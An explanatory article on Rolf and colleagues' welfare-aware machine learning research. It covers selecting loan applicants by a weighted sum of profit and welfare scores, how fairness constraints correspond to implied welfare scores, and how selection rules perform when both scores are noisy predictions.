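# Esther Rolf on welfare-aware machine learning: selecting people when profit and welfare compete

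## Combining profit and welfare in one selection rule

In welfare-aware machine learning, an automated decision rule serves both a public aim, such as borrowers' well-being, and a private one, such as a lender's profit. Most algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or which video a viewer sees next optimize a single measure of success. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, proposed giving each person a score for each aim and selecting people by a weighted sum of the two.

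Esther Rolf is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, and became an assistant professor at Boulder in 2024. In her January 2025 CV, she describes her field as statistical and geospatial machine learning, with applications in environmental monitoring. She wrote the paper as a doctoral student with Max Simchowitz, Sarah Dean, Lydia T. Liu, Moritz Hardt and Joshua Blumenstock, all then at Berkeley, and Daniel Björkegren of Brown University.

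The same seven people had presented an earlier version, *Balancing Competing Objectives for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning with Imperfect Data*, at a 2019 workshop on AI for social good at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It won a best paper award there. That version already included the two scores, the selection rule and a study of YouTube recommendations. For the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020, Rolf and colleagues added a study of abalone fishing, simulations and a section on fairness constraints. They also proved that each further sacrifice of profit yields a smaller gain in welfare, which they had only remarked on in 2019.

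### Why make welfare an explicit aim

Rolf and colleagues were motivated by the harm a selection rule can do to the people it selects. A loan can earn the lender money and leave the borrower worse off, and they cite research on payday loans as an example. How often this happens is an empirical question. Park, Blumenstock and Robinson (2022), in *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, reviewed the small literature on short-term, high-interest loans that people take out over their phones, and Blumenstock and colleagues report that no study finds a statistically significant negative impact. A few null results don't rule out harm, but they are a good reason to estimate a loan's effect on the borrower instead of assuming that it helps or harms.

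Researchers in fair machine learning had mostly responded to such harms with constraints such as demographic parity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Five of the seven authors had already found that this can backfire. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank whose loans change its borrowers' credit scores, using 301,536 real scores from 2003. Repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150, so a loan raised the expected score only if the chance of repayment was above two thirds. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led it to approve so many Black applicants with poor prospects that the group's expected average score fell. At a ratio of ten to one, the bank lent more cautiously and demographic parity did not lower the group's average.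 Maximising profit with no constraint lowered neither group's average at either ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that it never does so if every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score.

That proviso reconciles the 2018 result with the worry about payday loans. It is plausible for a bank that loses the whole principal in a default and earns only interest on a repaid loan, but it fails for any lender that profits from loans that hurt the borrower. The 2018 guarantee does not apply when such a lender pursues profit without constraint.

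Liu and colleagues also sketched an alternative to fairness constraints, in which the bank directly maximises the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a cap on the profit it gives up. In her Berkeley dissertation, *Incorporating Intent, Impact, and Context for Beneficial Machine Learning*, Rolf (2022) asks as a next step whether, given a model of how selection affects people, "could we conceivably encode welfare directly as an intent?" The 2020 paper shows how to do this for the whole population and for any welfare measure that assigns a number to each person.

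### Two scores and two totals

A selection rule is a function π. It takes what the decision-maker knows about a person, a list of features x, and returns a number π(x) between 0 and 1, the probability of selecting that person. Rolf and colleagues call it a policy. Each person also has a profit score p, the private return expected from selecting them, which may be money or user engagement, and a welfare score w, the change in welfare expected from selecting them. Either score can be negative. A rule then produces two totals:

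- profit: U_P(π) = E[p·π(x)]
- welfare: U_W(π) = E[w·π(x)]

E is the average over the population, so multiplying it by the number of people gives the sum. The second line assumes that welfare adds up across people. A person the rule turns away adds nothing to either total, so p and w must measure the difference between being selected and being turned away. If refusal itself does harm, w must be the effect of selection minus the effect of refusal. Liu and colleagues describe the same adjustment for their credit-score model.

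Usually no single rule maximizes both total profit and total welfare. A rule is Pareto-optimal when no other rule does better on both, and the Pareto frontier is the curve of profit and welfare totals that these rules achieve. A lender whose rule falls short of the frontier can increase both totals until it reaches the frontier, where any further gain in welfare reduces profit.

To move along the frontier, Rolf and colleagues use a trade-off weight α between 0 and 1 and look for the rule that maximises

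U_α(π) = (1 − α)·U_P(π) + α·U_W(π).

At α = 0 only profit counts, and at α = 1 only welfare. (In her dissertation, Rolf writes the weight as η.)

A rule that maximises this sum is Pareto-optimal, because a rule with more profit and more welfare would have a larger sum whatever the weight. But some Pareto-optimal rules do not maximise it for any α. Suppose a lender has only three rules to choose from, with profit and welfare totals of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). The third is Pareto-optimal because neither of the others beats it on both aims. Yet it never maximises the weighted sum, because its own sum is always 1 and the better of the other two always scores at least 2.

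The problem is that the lender cannot mix rules. If it could toss a coin between the first two, it would average (2, 2), and the third rule would no longer be Pareto-optimal. A set of rules is convex when it contains every such mixture of its members. The proof also requires the set to be compact, which ensures that it contains a best rule. The set of all selection rules is compact, for example, when the features can take only finitely many values.

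Under these two conditions, any Pareto-optimal rule π* maximises the weighted sum above for some α. Let W be the total welfare of π*. If no rule can reach higher welfare, α = 1 works. Otherwise, π* earns the most profit of all the rules whose welfare is at least W. We can replace that requirement by adding t units of profit for each unit of welfare above W and subtracting t for each unit below. Total profit and total welfare are both linear in π, so Sion's minimax theorem, which gives conditions for swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum, guarantees that π* is still a best choice for some t ≥ 0. It therefore maximises U_P + t·U_W. Dividing by 1 + t gives the weighted sum, with α = t/(1 + t).

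Putting a weight on welfare, requiring a minimum level of welfare, and capping lost profit, as the 2018 paper does, are three ways of picking the same rules. The easiest way to interpret a weight α is through the ratio t = α/(1 − α), which is the number of units of profit that one unit of welfare is worth. This is one at α = 0.5 and nine at α = 0.9.

### The rule when both scores are known

Suppose that the decision-maker knows p and w exactly for everyone. Real predictions contain errors, but this case gives the rule its form. Write s = (1 − α)p + αw for a person's combined score. The best rule selects everyone whose combined score is at least 0 and nobody else. The proof takes two lines:

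1. The weighted sum equals E[π(x)·s], and since π(x) lies between 0 and 1, π(x)·s can never exceed the larger of s and 0.
2. Setting π(x) = 1 when s ≥ 0 and π(x) = 0 when s < 0 reaches that ceiling for every person, so no rule can do better.

The proof can consider each applicant separately because the number of places isn't fixed, so the decision about one applicant doesn't constrain the decision about another. If a lender had money for only a hundred loans, zero would no longer be the right cut-off in general.

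To illustrate the rule, suppose four people apply for a loan, with profit and welfare scores (p, w) of A (3, 1), B (2, −4), C (−1, 4) and D (−3, 1). A is profitable to the lender and benefits from the loan. B is profitable but harmed by the loan, which is the case that the proviso in the 2018 theorem excludes. C would gain a lot at a small loss to the lender, and D would gain a little at a large one. The table gives each applicant's combined score at four weights, and the sums over the people selected.

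| α | A | B | C | D | Selected | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | A, B | 5 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | A, B, C | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | A, C | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −3.4 | 3.5 | 0.6 | A, C, D | −1 | 6 |

A lender who cares only about profit earns 5 units and does net harm. Raising α to 0.25 brings in C, which lowers profit by 1 unit and raises welfare by 4. At 0.5 the rule drops B, which lowers profit by 2 units and raises welfare by 4, a gain of 2 units of welfare per unit of profit lost. At 0.9 it brings in D, which lowers profit by 3 units and raises welfare by 1, a gain of a third of a unit of welfare per unit of profit lost, and the lender now loses money overall.

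As the weight α on welfare rises, the rule first makes the changes that gain the most welfare per unit of profit lost. C offers 4 units of welfare per unit of profit lost, so it enters when a unit of welfare counts for a quarter of a unit of profit, at α = 0.2. B leaves when a unit of welfare counts for half a unit of profit (α = 1/3), and D enters when it counts for 3 units (α = 0.75).

With profit on the horizontal axis and welfare on the vertical, the frontier is steep at the profit-maximising end, where giving up a little profit gains a lot of welfare, and nearly flat at the welfare-maximising end. The curve is concave, a pattern economists call diminishing returns.

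The frontier is concave in general because rules can be mixed. A weighted coin toss can choose between any two rules on the frontier. The mixture's totals lie on the straight line joining the two rules' points, and the best rule with the same profit has at least as much welfare. So the frontier never falls below a line between two of its points, which is what concave means. In the example, mixtures also fill the gaps between the four corners. A lender that must break even could always accept A and C, and accept D with probability two-thirds, for a profit of 0 and a welfare total of about 5.67.

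The example also shows that the safer-sounding rule of approving only people who score well on both aims can produce less profit and less welfare than another rule. It selects A alone, for totals of (3, 1), while accepting A and C, and B with probability three quarters, yields (3.5, 2). The welfare gained from C outweighs the harm to B, provided one is willing to add the two together.

The analysis so far covers only the population at the time of the decision. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked what happens when applicants return with changed scores. They combine a lender's loss and unfairness between groups in the same kind of weighted sum, then evaluate each rule on the population it produces. A rule that was Pareto-optimal beforehand can turn out worse than a fairer one for the lender, the applicants or both, and better for neither.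 On FICO credit scores, this happened to rules with small fairness weights when the model assumed that refusing an applicant costs the lender nothing.

A lender using the method of Rolf and colleagues could capture part of this effect by including the profit from a borrower's later loans in the profit score p. It could not use that profit in place of the welfare score w, because Valdrighi and colleagues found that when a lender's loss depends on how accurately it sorts applicants, the loss can fall because applicants have become less able to repay.

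## Choosing the welfare measure and its weight

A lender must first decide what counts as welfare, which change in welfare counts as zero, and how large to make α. Rolf and colleagues concede that their approach "shifts much of the difficulty" to defining and predicting welfare, which researchers and policymakers still debate.

### The measure, its zero and its scale

A convenient measure can be badly wrong. Rolf gives the example of medical spending, which some algorithms use as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients have historically had lower medical costs than white patients, so these algorithms underestimate Black patients' needs.

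The two data studies in the 2020 paper used stand-ins for welfare. For abalone, an edible sea snail, the stand-in is the animal's age, because catching older animals is more sustainable. For YouTube videos, it is the estimated probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Later studies of lending instead measured borrowers' welfare in experiments.

The zero point of the welfare score matters because the rule selects everyone whose combined score is at least 0. In the abalone study, the welfare score is proportional to log(age/10), so catching an animal younger than ten counts as a harm and catching an older one counts as a benefit. The ten-year cutoff is a convention. If the welfare score is meant to be the difference between catching an animal and leaving it in the sea, it is hard to see how catching a twelve-year-old abalone helps the stock.

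Moving the zero point of the welfare scale can change who gets selected. In the earlier lending example, the rule accepted two of the four applicants, A and C, at α = 0.5. Adding 3 to everyone's welfare score leaves their welfare ranking unchanged, but it raises the combined scores of B and D from −1 to 0.5, so the lender accepts all four.

The YouTube study gives two formulas for the welfare score that place zero at different points. If s is the probability that a video promotes a conspiracy theory, Rolf and colleagues define the score as 0.95 − s in the main text, but as (1 − s) − 0.95, or 0.05 − s, in the appendix. A video with s = 0.5 scores +0.45 on the first formula and −0.45 on the second. The appendix version fits their stated aim of setting zero at the median video's quality of 0.95.

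The size of α can't be interpreted until the two scores have units. Doubling every welfare score at α = 0.5 has the same effect as raising α to two thirds. If both scores are in dollars, α = 0.5 means that a dollar for the borrower counts as much as a dollar for the lender. There is no natural exchange rate between abalone age and profit, so Rolf and colleagues rescaled the welfare scores to have the same standard deviation (a measure of spread) as the profit scores. This makes α easier to interpret, but it also makes the weight on welfare depend on the sample. If the animals had been closer in age, a year's difference would have counted for more.

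### Fairness constraints as implied welfare scores

A lender that cannot name a welfare measure may still accept a fairness constraint. Rolf and colleagues prove that maximising profit under a constraint such as demographic parity selects the same people as maximising the combined score, if the welfare scores are chosen suitably.

Let β_A and β_B be the shares of groups A and B that a rule selects, so that β_A = E[π(x) | group A]. Demographic parity requires β_A = β_B. The relaxed form allows a gap of up to ε:

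|β_A − β_B| ≤ ε.

At ε = 0.05, a lender that approves 60% of group B must approve between 55% and 65% of group A. As Rolf points out, the lender can still decide which members of each group to approve. It could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other.

Whatever share of a group a profit-seeking lender approves, it earns the most by taking the most profitable applicants. It therefore approves everyone whose profit score p is at or above a threshold, t_A for group A and t_B for group B. With no constraint, both thresholds are 0. If a smaller share of A than of B is profitable, a binding constraint pushes t_A below 0 and t_B above it, so the lender accepts some loss-making members of A and refuses some profitable members of B.

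The combined score can produce the same thresholds. Suppose everyone in a group has the same welfare score w. The rule selects a member when (1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0, which is the same as p ≥ −αw/(1 − α). Setting the right-hand side equal to t gives

w = −((1 − α)/α)·t.

For example, if α = 0.5 and the thresholds are −0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, the fraction is 1 and the welfare scores are +0.5 and −0.2. A member of A with a profit score of −0.3 then has a combined score of 0.1, so the rule selects them. A member of B with a profit score of 0.1 has a combined score of −0.05, so the rule does not select them. The thresholds give the same two decisions, as would α = 0.2 with welfare scores of +2 and −0.8.

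These scores reproduce the constraint at only one value of ε. If the lender relaxes the constraint, both thresholds move towards 0 and the formula gives new scores. In their Theorem C.3, Rolf and colleagues find a single set of scores that works for every ε, so that only α has to change. They assume two groups and a continuous distribution of profit scores, and assign the welfare scores as follows:

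- A member of B gets −1 if their profit score lies between 0 and B's threshold under exact parity.
- A member of A gets −p/t_B if their profit score p lies between A's threshold under exact parity and 0. Here t_B is B's threshold at the value of ε that puts A's threshold exactly at p.
- Everyone else gets 0.

The matching weight is α = t_B/(1 + t_B), which rises as the constraint tightens.

The score for group A can be simplified. Let q_A and q_B be the two groups' shares of the population. At the best thresholds, the lender cannot gain by approving slightly more of both groups while keeping the gap between them fixed. The extra applicants would be at the thresholds, so the profit from them is proportional to q_A·t_A + q_B·t_B, which must equal 0. So −t_A/t_B = q_B/q_A whenever the constraint binds, and every member of A with a non-zero score has the same score, q_B/q_A.

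In the example above, B must be 2.5 times as large as A, and the scores are +2.5 and −1. At α = 1/6, these scores give thresholds of −0.5 and 0.2. At α = 1/11, they give thresholds of −0.25 and 0.1, which correspond to a looser constraint.

### What the implied scores mean in lending

Rolf and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the TransUnion credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 4. An applicant who repays with probability ρ therefore has a profit score of ρ − 4(1 − ρ), or 5ρ − 4, which is 0 when ρ is 80%. Black applicants make up 12% of the population and white applicants 88%.

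Rolf and colleagues searched over pairs of thresholds and found negative thresholds for Black applicants and positive ones for white applicants. As ε grew, both generally moved towards 0, though not perfectly steadily, because real credit scores come in steps. Only applicants near the 80% cut-off received non-zero welfare scores. The researchers think this highlights a limitation of fairness criteria, which affect only people within a bounded distance of the profit-maximising cut-off.

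Rolf and colleagues are right about the decisions, but the zeros come from how they built the scores. Giving every member of A a score of q_B/q_A and every member of B a score of −1 would select the same people at every ε. They note that the scores are not unique and sketch another version with the groups' roles swapped.

The scores are worked out backwards from the constraint and depend on the sizes of the groups. They do not measure anyone's welfare. With a population that is 12% Black and 88% white, a Black applicant near the cut-off has a score of about 7.3, against −1 for a white applicant. The ratio is that large because one more approval raises the smaller group's approval rate 7.3 times as much as the larger group's. If the Black share doubled to 24%, the score would fall to about 3.2, even if the effect of a loan on each borrower stayed the same.

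Liu and colleagues' results show the gap between implied and actual welfare more clearly. At this four-to-one ratio, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average credit score, so it must have extended loans to people whose chance of repayment was below two-thirds, the point at which a loan starts to help. Under the theorem, those people have positive welfare scores, even though a loan would lower their credit scores on average.

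The equivalence is still a useful check on a fairness constraint, because a lender can work out which welfare scores would justify the constraint and decide whether it believes them. The lender may have evidence that loans help one group more than the other, in which case group membership helps predict a loan's effect on welfare. If it values equal approval rates for their own sake, it doesn't need to call the scores welfare.

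### Inferring values from an existing programme

A policymaker can also look for weights in past decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a way to do this in *What Do Policies Value?* and applied it to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. Björkegren and Blumenstock also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

A programme may put a household first because the household will benefit more or because the policymaker gives its benefits more weight. Suppose a grant would raise consumption by 3 units in household X and by 1 unit in household Y. The programme would then rank X above Y as long as the weight on X is more than a third of the weight on Y. Inferring anything about the weights from the ranking therefore requires estimates of the benefits.

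Björkegren and colleagues therefore first estimate how much the programme changes each household's consumption, child health and school attendance. They then define the value of helping a household as its welfare weight times the sum of these effects, each multiplied by a value for that outcome, plus a constant for receiving the programme at all. Using a statistical model that allows for some error in the programme's ranking of households, they find the weights and values that make the actual ranking most likely.

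PROGRESA was more likely to reach indigenous households, who also benefited the most from it. After accounting for these larger benefits, Björkegren and colleagues found no higher weight on indigenous households and possibly a lower one. The ranking was consistent with extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households. These weights resembled the answers that Mexican residents gave in a 2023 survey about hypothetical allocations. The estimates also strongly rejected the hypothesis that the programme valued consumption, health and schooling as the households themselves did.

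The choice of outcome can change which households should get priority. According to Björkegren and colleagues, a policymaker who cared only about schooling should favour richer households, while one who cared only about consumption should favour indigenous households.

The method needs good estimates of who benefits, which are easiest to get from a randomised trial. In its full form, it also needs a characteristic that affects how much a household benefits but that the policymaker does not value in itself. If the policymaker does value it, the model will attribute part of that preference to something else. The weights are only those that fit the ranking, which officials may have chosen by mistake or for reasons the model leaves out.

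The same reasoning can put limits on a lender's α. Applicant C in the earlier example becomes acceptable at α = 0.2, so a lender that knows both scores and refuses C must have an α below 0.2. This limit describes the lender's current behavior, and a regulator might well want a higher α.

### When one score per person is not enough

Even a well-chosen welfare score relies on assumptions about how people's gains combine and how people behave. Rolf and colleagues assume that total welfare is the sum of each person's welfare. If one rule gives 10 units of welfare to one person and none to another, and a second rule gives each of them 4, the first has the higher total, although many people would prefer the second.

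Rolf and colleagues defend addition as the standard approach in the social sciences, dating to the economist Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, and leave alternatives to future research. They also argue that the fairness result lets additive scores express collective aims. But the α that achieves a given ε depends on how profit scores are distributed in both groups, so the lender has to solve the fairness problem before it can choose α.

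In a 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, the computer scientists Nir Rosenfeld and Haifeng Xu argue more broadly for building welfare economics into machine learning. They propose multiplying each person's gain by a weight before adding the gains together, so that a gain to a poor person, for example, can count for more. The combined-score rule still works with these weights if the lender fixes them in advance.

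*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, a revision of May 2026, also lists measures other than the sum of gains. One subtracts a penalty for inequality, another takes the geometric mean, and a third counts only the worst-off person. If each person's gain in the example is their whole welfare, the last two measures both give the first rule 0 and the second rule 4. Under such measures, the value of selecting one person can depend on who else is selected, so a fixed score for each person is not enough.

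The basic rule also assumes that the lender can accept everyone whose combined score is at least 0. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that most decisions about people involve something scarce, such as jobs or a bank's funds, and propose adding these limits to the problem as constraints. If all loans are the same size and the lender can make only k of them, it should rank applicants by combined score and accept the top k, leaving out anyone below 0. If loans differ in size and the budget only has to hold on average, the lender should rank by combined score per dollar lent.

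A limit on the number of loans can also change the total welfare that a given α produces. At α = 0.25, the lender in the earlier example accepted A, B and C, for a total welfare of 1. If it can give only two loans, it accepts A and B, and total welfare falls to −3. A lender that chose α without a limit should choose α again once it has one.

The assumption that people do not change their behaviour in response to the rule is harder to fix. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that uses a model to decide which students get help with an exit exam. Some of the selected students may decline, leaving places empty. Other students may work to appear qualified, or cheat. Equal selection rates may also mean little if members of one group never apply. In the 2026 revision, Rosenfeld and Xu name the 2020 paper among works that model who gets what but largely leave out people's own choices.

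Self-reported welfare is especially exposed to manipulation. If a lender asks applicants how much a loan would help them and favours those who report the most, everyone has a reason to give the highest possible answer, and the answers become useless. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest treating the problem as a game in which the decision-maker announces a rule and people respond to it. The decision-maker's task is to find the rule that gives the best result after people have responded. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that researchers have done little work on the case where people also compete with one another for places.

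Payments are another possible solution. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes auctions because only users know how much they value an accurate prediction. For linear classifiers trained with stable algorithms, the payments total at most a constant. Whether this result extends to decision trees or deep neural networks is an open question. A lender would also have to adapt the idea, since its applicants want loans rather than accurate predictions, and many have little money to pay with.

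All these repairs rest on the assumption that a better selection rule is worth building. In her dissertation, Rolf warns that effort spent on machine learning can divert resources from the underlying social problem. Predictions of poverty from satellite images and phone data can help direct aid to the poorest people where censuses are sparse, but relying on them can also weaken the incentive to collect better data. She adds that the potential harms of some systems outweigh their potential benefits, and that nobody should deploy these systems without major changes. A lender's selection rule determines only who gets the loan on offer. If the interest rate leaves most borrowers worse off, lowering it may help them more than any choice of α.

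## Selecting with predicted scores that contain errors

A lender rarely knows an applicant's true profit score p or welfare score w, so it relies on predictions, p̂ and ŵ, from models fitted to past data. Rolf and colleagues derive the best selection rule that uses only these two predictions, and give an upper limit on how much worse simpler rules can perform.

### The best rule based on two predictions

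Suppose that 100 applicants each have a predicted profit score of −1 and a predicted welfare score of 4, the same as applicant C in the earlier example. A rule that uses only the predictions cannot distinguish between them, so only their average true scores matter. If those averages are −1 and 0.5, the average combined score at α = 0.5 is −0.25. The lender should turn all 100 away, even though their predicted combined score is 1.5.

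Theorem 4.1 in the 2020 paper makes this general. Write

- μ_P = E[p | p̂, ŵ]
- μ_W = E[w | p̂, ŵ]

for the average true scores among people who share the same pair of predictions. The best rule selects everyone for whom (1 − α)μ_P + αμ_W ≥ 0. The proof is the one for known scores, with each group's average combined score in place of an individual's.

Both averages depend on both predictions. If the borrowers who repay also tend to be the ones who benefit, a high p̂ suggests a high w. The best rule then uses the profit prediction even at α = 1, when profit has no weight.

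The frontier for rules based on predictions is concave, by the same coin-toss argument as before. It never rises above the frontier for known scores, because any rule that uses p̂ and ŵ is also a rule that uses the applicant's features, and the frontier for known scores already accounts for all such rules. The two frontiers coincide if each prediction equals the expected score given all the features.

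### The plug-in rule and calibration

The averages μ_P and μ_W depend on true scores across the whole population, which the lender doesn't have. The obvious shortcut is to treat the predictions as true and select everyone for whom

(1 − α)p̂ + αŵ ≥ 0.

This is the plug-in rule. It matches the best rule if the scores are calibrated, meaning that μ_P = p̂ and μ_W = ŵ for every pair of predictions. For example, people with predictions of −1 and 4 must have true averages of −1 and 4.

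Calibrated scores can be inaccurate. For example, a pair of models that predicts the population averages for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns every applicant the same scores. The plug-in rule is still the best rule to use with these poor predictions.

The condition is also stricter than it looks, because it involves both predictions at once. A welfare prediction can be right on average at every value of ŵ and still be too low for people with a high p̂. Rolf and colleagues say that under typical conditions ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data, produces this kind of calibration. That is plausible if the welfare model comes close to the expected welfare score given all the features, because the profit prediction then adds no information about welfare. It is less plausible when welfare data are scarce, or when the profit model uses a feature the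 welfare model lacks, such as credit history.

### How much the errors can cost

Proposition 4.3 limits the loss from using the plug-in rule, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Let π* be the best rule for known scores and π̂ the plug-in rule. Then

U_α(π*) − U_α(π̂) ≤ (1 − α)·E|p̂ − p| + α·E|ŵ − w|.

The right-hand side is the mean absolute error of each prediction, weighted by how much that score counts. The proof takes four steps:

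1. Let s be a person's true combined score and e = (1 − α)(p̂ − p) + α(ŵ − w) the error in it. The plug-in rule selects the person if s + e ≥ 0.
2. If the two rules disagree about the person, s and s + e lie on opposite sides of zero (or one of them is zero), so |e| is at least |s|.
3. A wrong decision costs |s|, either as a gain missed or as a loss incurred. It therefore costs at most |e|.
4. The average loss is at most E|e|, and |e| is at most (1 − α)|p̂ − p| + α|ŵ − w|.

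Applicant C has a true combined score of 1.5 at α = 0.5. If the model predicts a welfare score of 2 instead of 4, the combined score drops to 0.5, but the lender still accepts C and loses nothing. If the model predicts 0, the combined score drops to −0.5, so the lender refuses C and forgoes 1.5. This loss is smaller than the error in the combined score, which is 2.

The bound is loose because it charges for every error, including errors about people so far from the cut-off that no plausible mistake would change the decision. To get a sharper result, Rolf and colleagues assume that the true scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations σ_p and σ_w, and correlation ρ. The prediction errors average zero, are independent of the true scores, and have tails no heavier than those of normal distributions with standard deviations σ_εp and σ_εw. Two quantities then matter:

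- σ_y² = α²σ_w² + (1 − α)²σ_p² + 2ρα(1 − α)σ_wσ_p, the variance of the true combined score
- σ̃² = 4(α²σ_εw² + (1 − α)²σ_εp²), a cautious measure of the error in it

With known scores, the best rule achieves σ_y/√(2π) per person. Proposition 4.4 says that the plug-in rule achieves at least this share of it:

(σ_y² − σ̃²)/(σ_y² + σ̃²).

The share is near 1 when errors are small. It reaches zero when σ̃² equals σ_y², and beyond that the proposition says nothing useful.

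The factor of 4 in σ̃² allows for correlation between the two errors, and it drops to 1 if they are independent. Rolf and colleagues plot the bound for true scores of variance 1, with error standard deviations of 0.1 for profit and 0.5 for welfare. At α = 0.5, with uncorrelated true scores, the guaranteed share is 32%, or 77% if the errors are independent. If they are also normal, the actual share is σ_y/√(σ_y² + σ̃²), again with the factor of 1, or 94%. A lender's rule may therefore work well even when the bound from Proposition 4.4 is low.

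A positive correlation between profit and welfare raises both the best achievable total and the guaranteed share. In the same example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the cautious guarantee from 32% to 49%. When the correlation is negative, profit and welfare partly cancel, so more combined scores fall near zero, where small errors change who is selected.

### Simulated errors

Rolf and colleagues tested the plug-in rule on artificial data. They drew true scores from a normal distribution with variance 1, added normally distributed errors, and traced the resulting frontier in 100 trials of 5,000 individuals each.

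Using uncorrelated scores, Rolf and her coauthors raised the standard deviation of the welfare error from 0.5 to 2 while keeping that of the profit error at 0.5, then raised the latter to 2 as well. As the errors grew, the frontiers fell further below the exact one and varied more from trial to trial.

They then varied the correlation from −1 to 1, once with both error standard deviations at 1 and once with 0.5 for profit and 2 for welfare. With unequal standard deviations, a positive correlation moved the frontier outwards and a negative one moved it inwards. But at a correlation of 0.5, raising α far enough made total welfare fall. The researchers attribute this to the correlation, because it means the plug-in rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

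### Two worked cases

The unequal-error setting has an exact solution. The following calculations, which are not in the paper, assume that true profit (p) and true welfare (w) each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the prediction errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations (sd) of 0.5 for profit and 2 for welfare. If S is any weighted sum of the two predictions, selecting everyone with S ≥ 0 gives an average welfare of Cov(w, S)/(sd(S)·√(2π)) per applicant. Replacing w with p gives the average profit.

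**Uncorrelated scores.** The predictions have variances of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and 1 + 4 = 5. A high prediction is usually high partly because of a lucky error, so the best estimate of the true score lies closer to the average. Here the best estimates are 0.8p̂ for profit and 0.2ŵ for welfare, and the best rule selects everyone for whom

(1 − α)·0.8p̂ + α·0.2ŵ ≥ 0.

At α = 0.8 both coefficients are 0.16, so the rule selects everyone with p̂ + ŵ ≥ 0. The plug-in rule selects the same people at α = 0.5. A lender who sets α = 0.5, intending to value welfare and profit equally, therefore acts as if a unit of welfare were worth four units of profit.

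This lender, who takes the predictions at face value, gets 0.160 of profit and 0.160 of welfare per applicant. The best rule for someone who values the two equally is the plug-in rule at α = 0.2, which gives 0.319 of profit and 0.080 of welfare. The weighted sum at α = 0.5 is 0.199 for that rule and 0.160 for the lender, so the lender loses about a fifth of what is achievable with these predictions.

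Each plug-in rule is the best rule for some other weight, so together the rules still trace the best frontier these predictions allow. A lender can still choose well by picking a point for its true profit and welfare totals and ignoring its α. But this depends on the average scores being zero. With other averages, pulling predictions towards them adds a constant to the formula, and the plug-in rule will generally miss the frontier as well.

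Rolf and colleagues say that their uncorrelated noisy scores satisfy the calibration condition, and Rolf repeats the claim in her dissertation, but it is wrong. Calibration requires errors to average zero at each predicted value, yet among applicants with a welfare prediction of 2, the average true score in this case is 0.4. This happens because errors that are independent of the true score still depend on the prediction. The mistake does not invalidate the simulated frontiers, but it means that a rule's stated α is the weight for which the rule is optimal only if the two predictions need the same proportional correction.

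**Scores with a correlation of 0.5.** The best estimate of welfare is now

μ_W = p̂/3 + ŵ/6.

The profit prediction is much less noisy than the welfare prediction, so it gets twice the weight, even in an estimate of welfare. The table gives the average results per applicant.

| Who is selected | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted profit at least 0 (plug-in, α = 0) | 0.357 | 0.178 |
| Plug-in rule at α = 1/3 | 0.288 | 0.230 |
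| Predicted welfare at least 0 (plug-in, α = 1) | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| True welfare at least 0 | 0.199 | 0.399 |

A lender that cared only about welfare should set α to 1/3 in the plug-in rule, because that weights p̂ and ŵ in the same two-to-one ratio as the best estimate of welfare. Raising α further lowers both total profit and total welfare. At α = 1, the lender produces no more welfare than if it had selected on predicted profit alone, and it earns a quarter as much profit.

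This explains why welfare falls in the simulations. Welfare also falls when both errors have a standard deviation of 1, but its peak, at α = 7/9, is only 3% higher than its value at α = 1, so the drop would be hard to see on a graph.

### Checking and repairing the scores

Rolf and colleagues recommend measuring each model's error on data held out from training, to find out when predictions are too poor to use. The mean absolute errors can also be used in Proposition 4.3 to bound the plug-in rule's loss. For the uncorrelated case above, at α = 0.5, that loss is at most about 1.0 per applicant. Even the best rule for known scores earns only 0.28, so a lender who refused everybody would lose less than the bound allows. The plug-in rule's true loss is 0.12, so the bound is informative mainly when it is small.

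Held-out data usually record outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, rather than expected scores. Outcomes vary around the expected score, which inflates the measured error, so the bound remains valid but becomes even looser. Predicted welfare is harder to check because nobody both receives a loan and is refused it. The lender can't observe the loan's effect on any one borrower and has to compare groups, ideally in an experiment that assigns loans by lottery.

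Even when prediction errors are small, α may not weight profit and welfare as the lender intends. The lender can correct this by recalibrating on a held-out sample that contains both true scores. It can fit one regression that predicts p from both p̂ and ŵ and another that predicts w from the same pair, then use the fitted values in place of the original predictions. In the correlated case, with a large enough sample, the welfare regression would recover the coefficients 1/3 and 1/6.

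Recalibrating each score separately isn't enough to improve selection. In the correlated case, it would replace ŵ with 0.2ŵ, which is right on average at every value of ŵ. But at α = 1, a lender would still select everyone with ŵ ≥ 0, the same people as before, so average welfare would stay at 0.178.

If the scores are normally distributed, a straight-line regression is enough. Otherwise the lender can sort people into cells by their two predictions and average the true scores in each cell. With ten bands per score, this takes a manageable 100 cells, but a programme that scored five outcomes would need 100,000. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) discusses a weaker condition for such problems, decision calibration, which requires predictions to be right on average only within the groups that matter for choosing an action. For a lender, one such group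 would be the people a given rule accepts.

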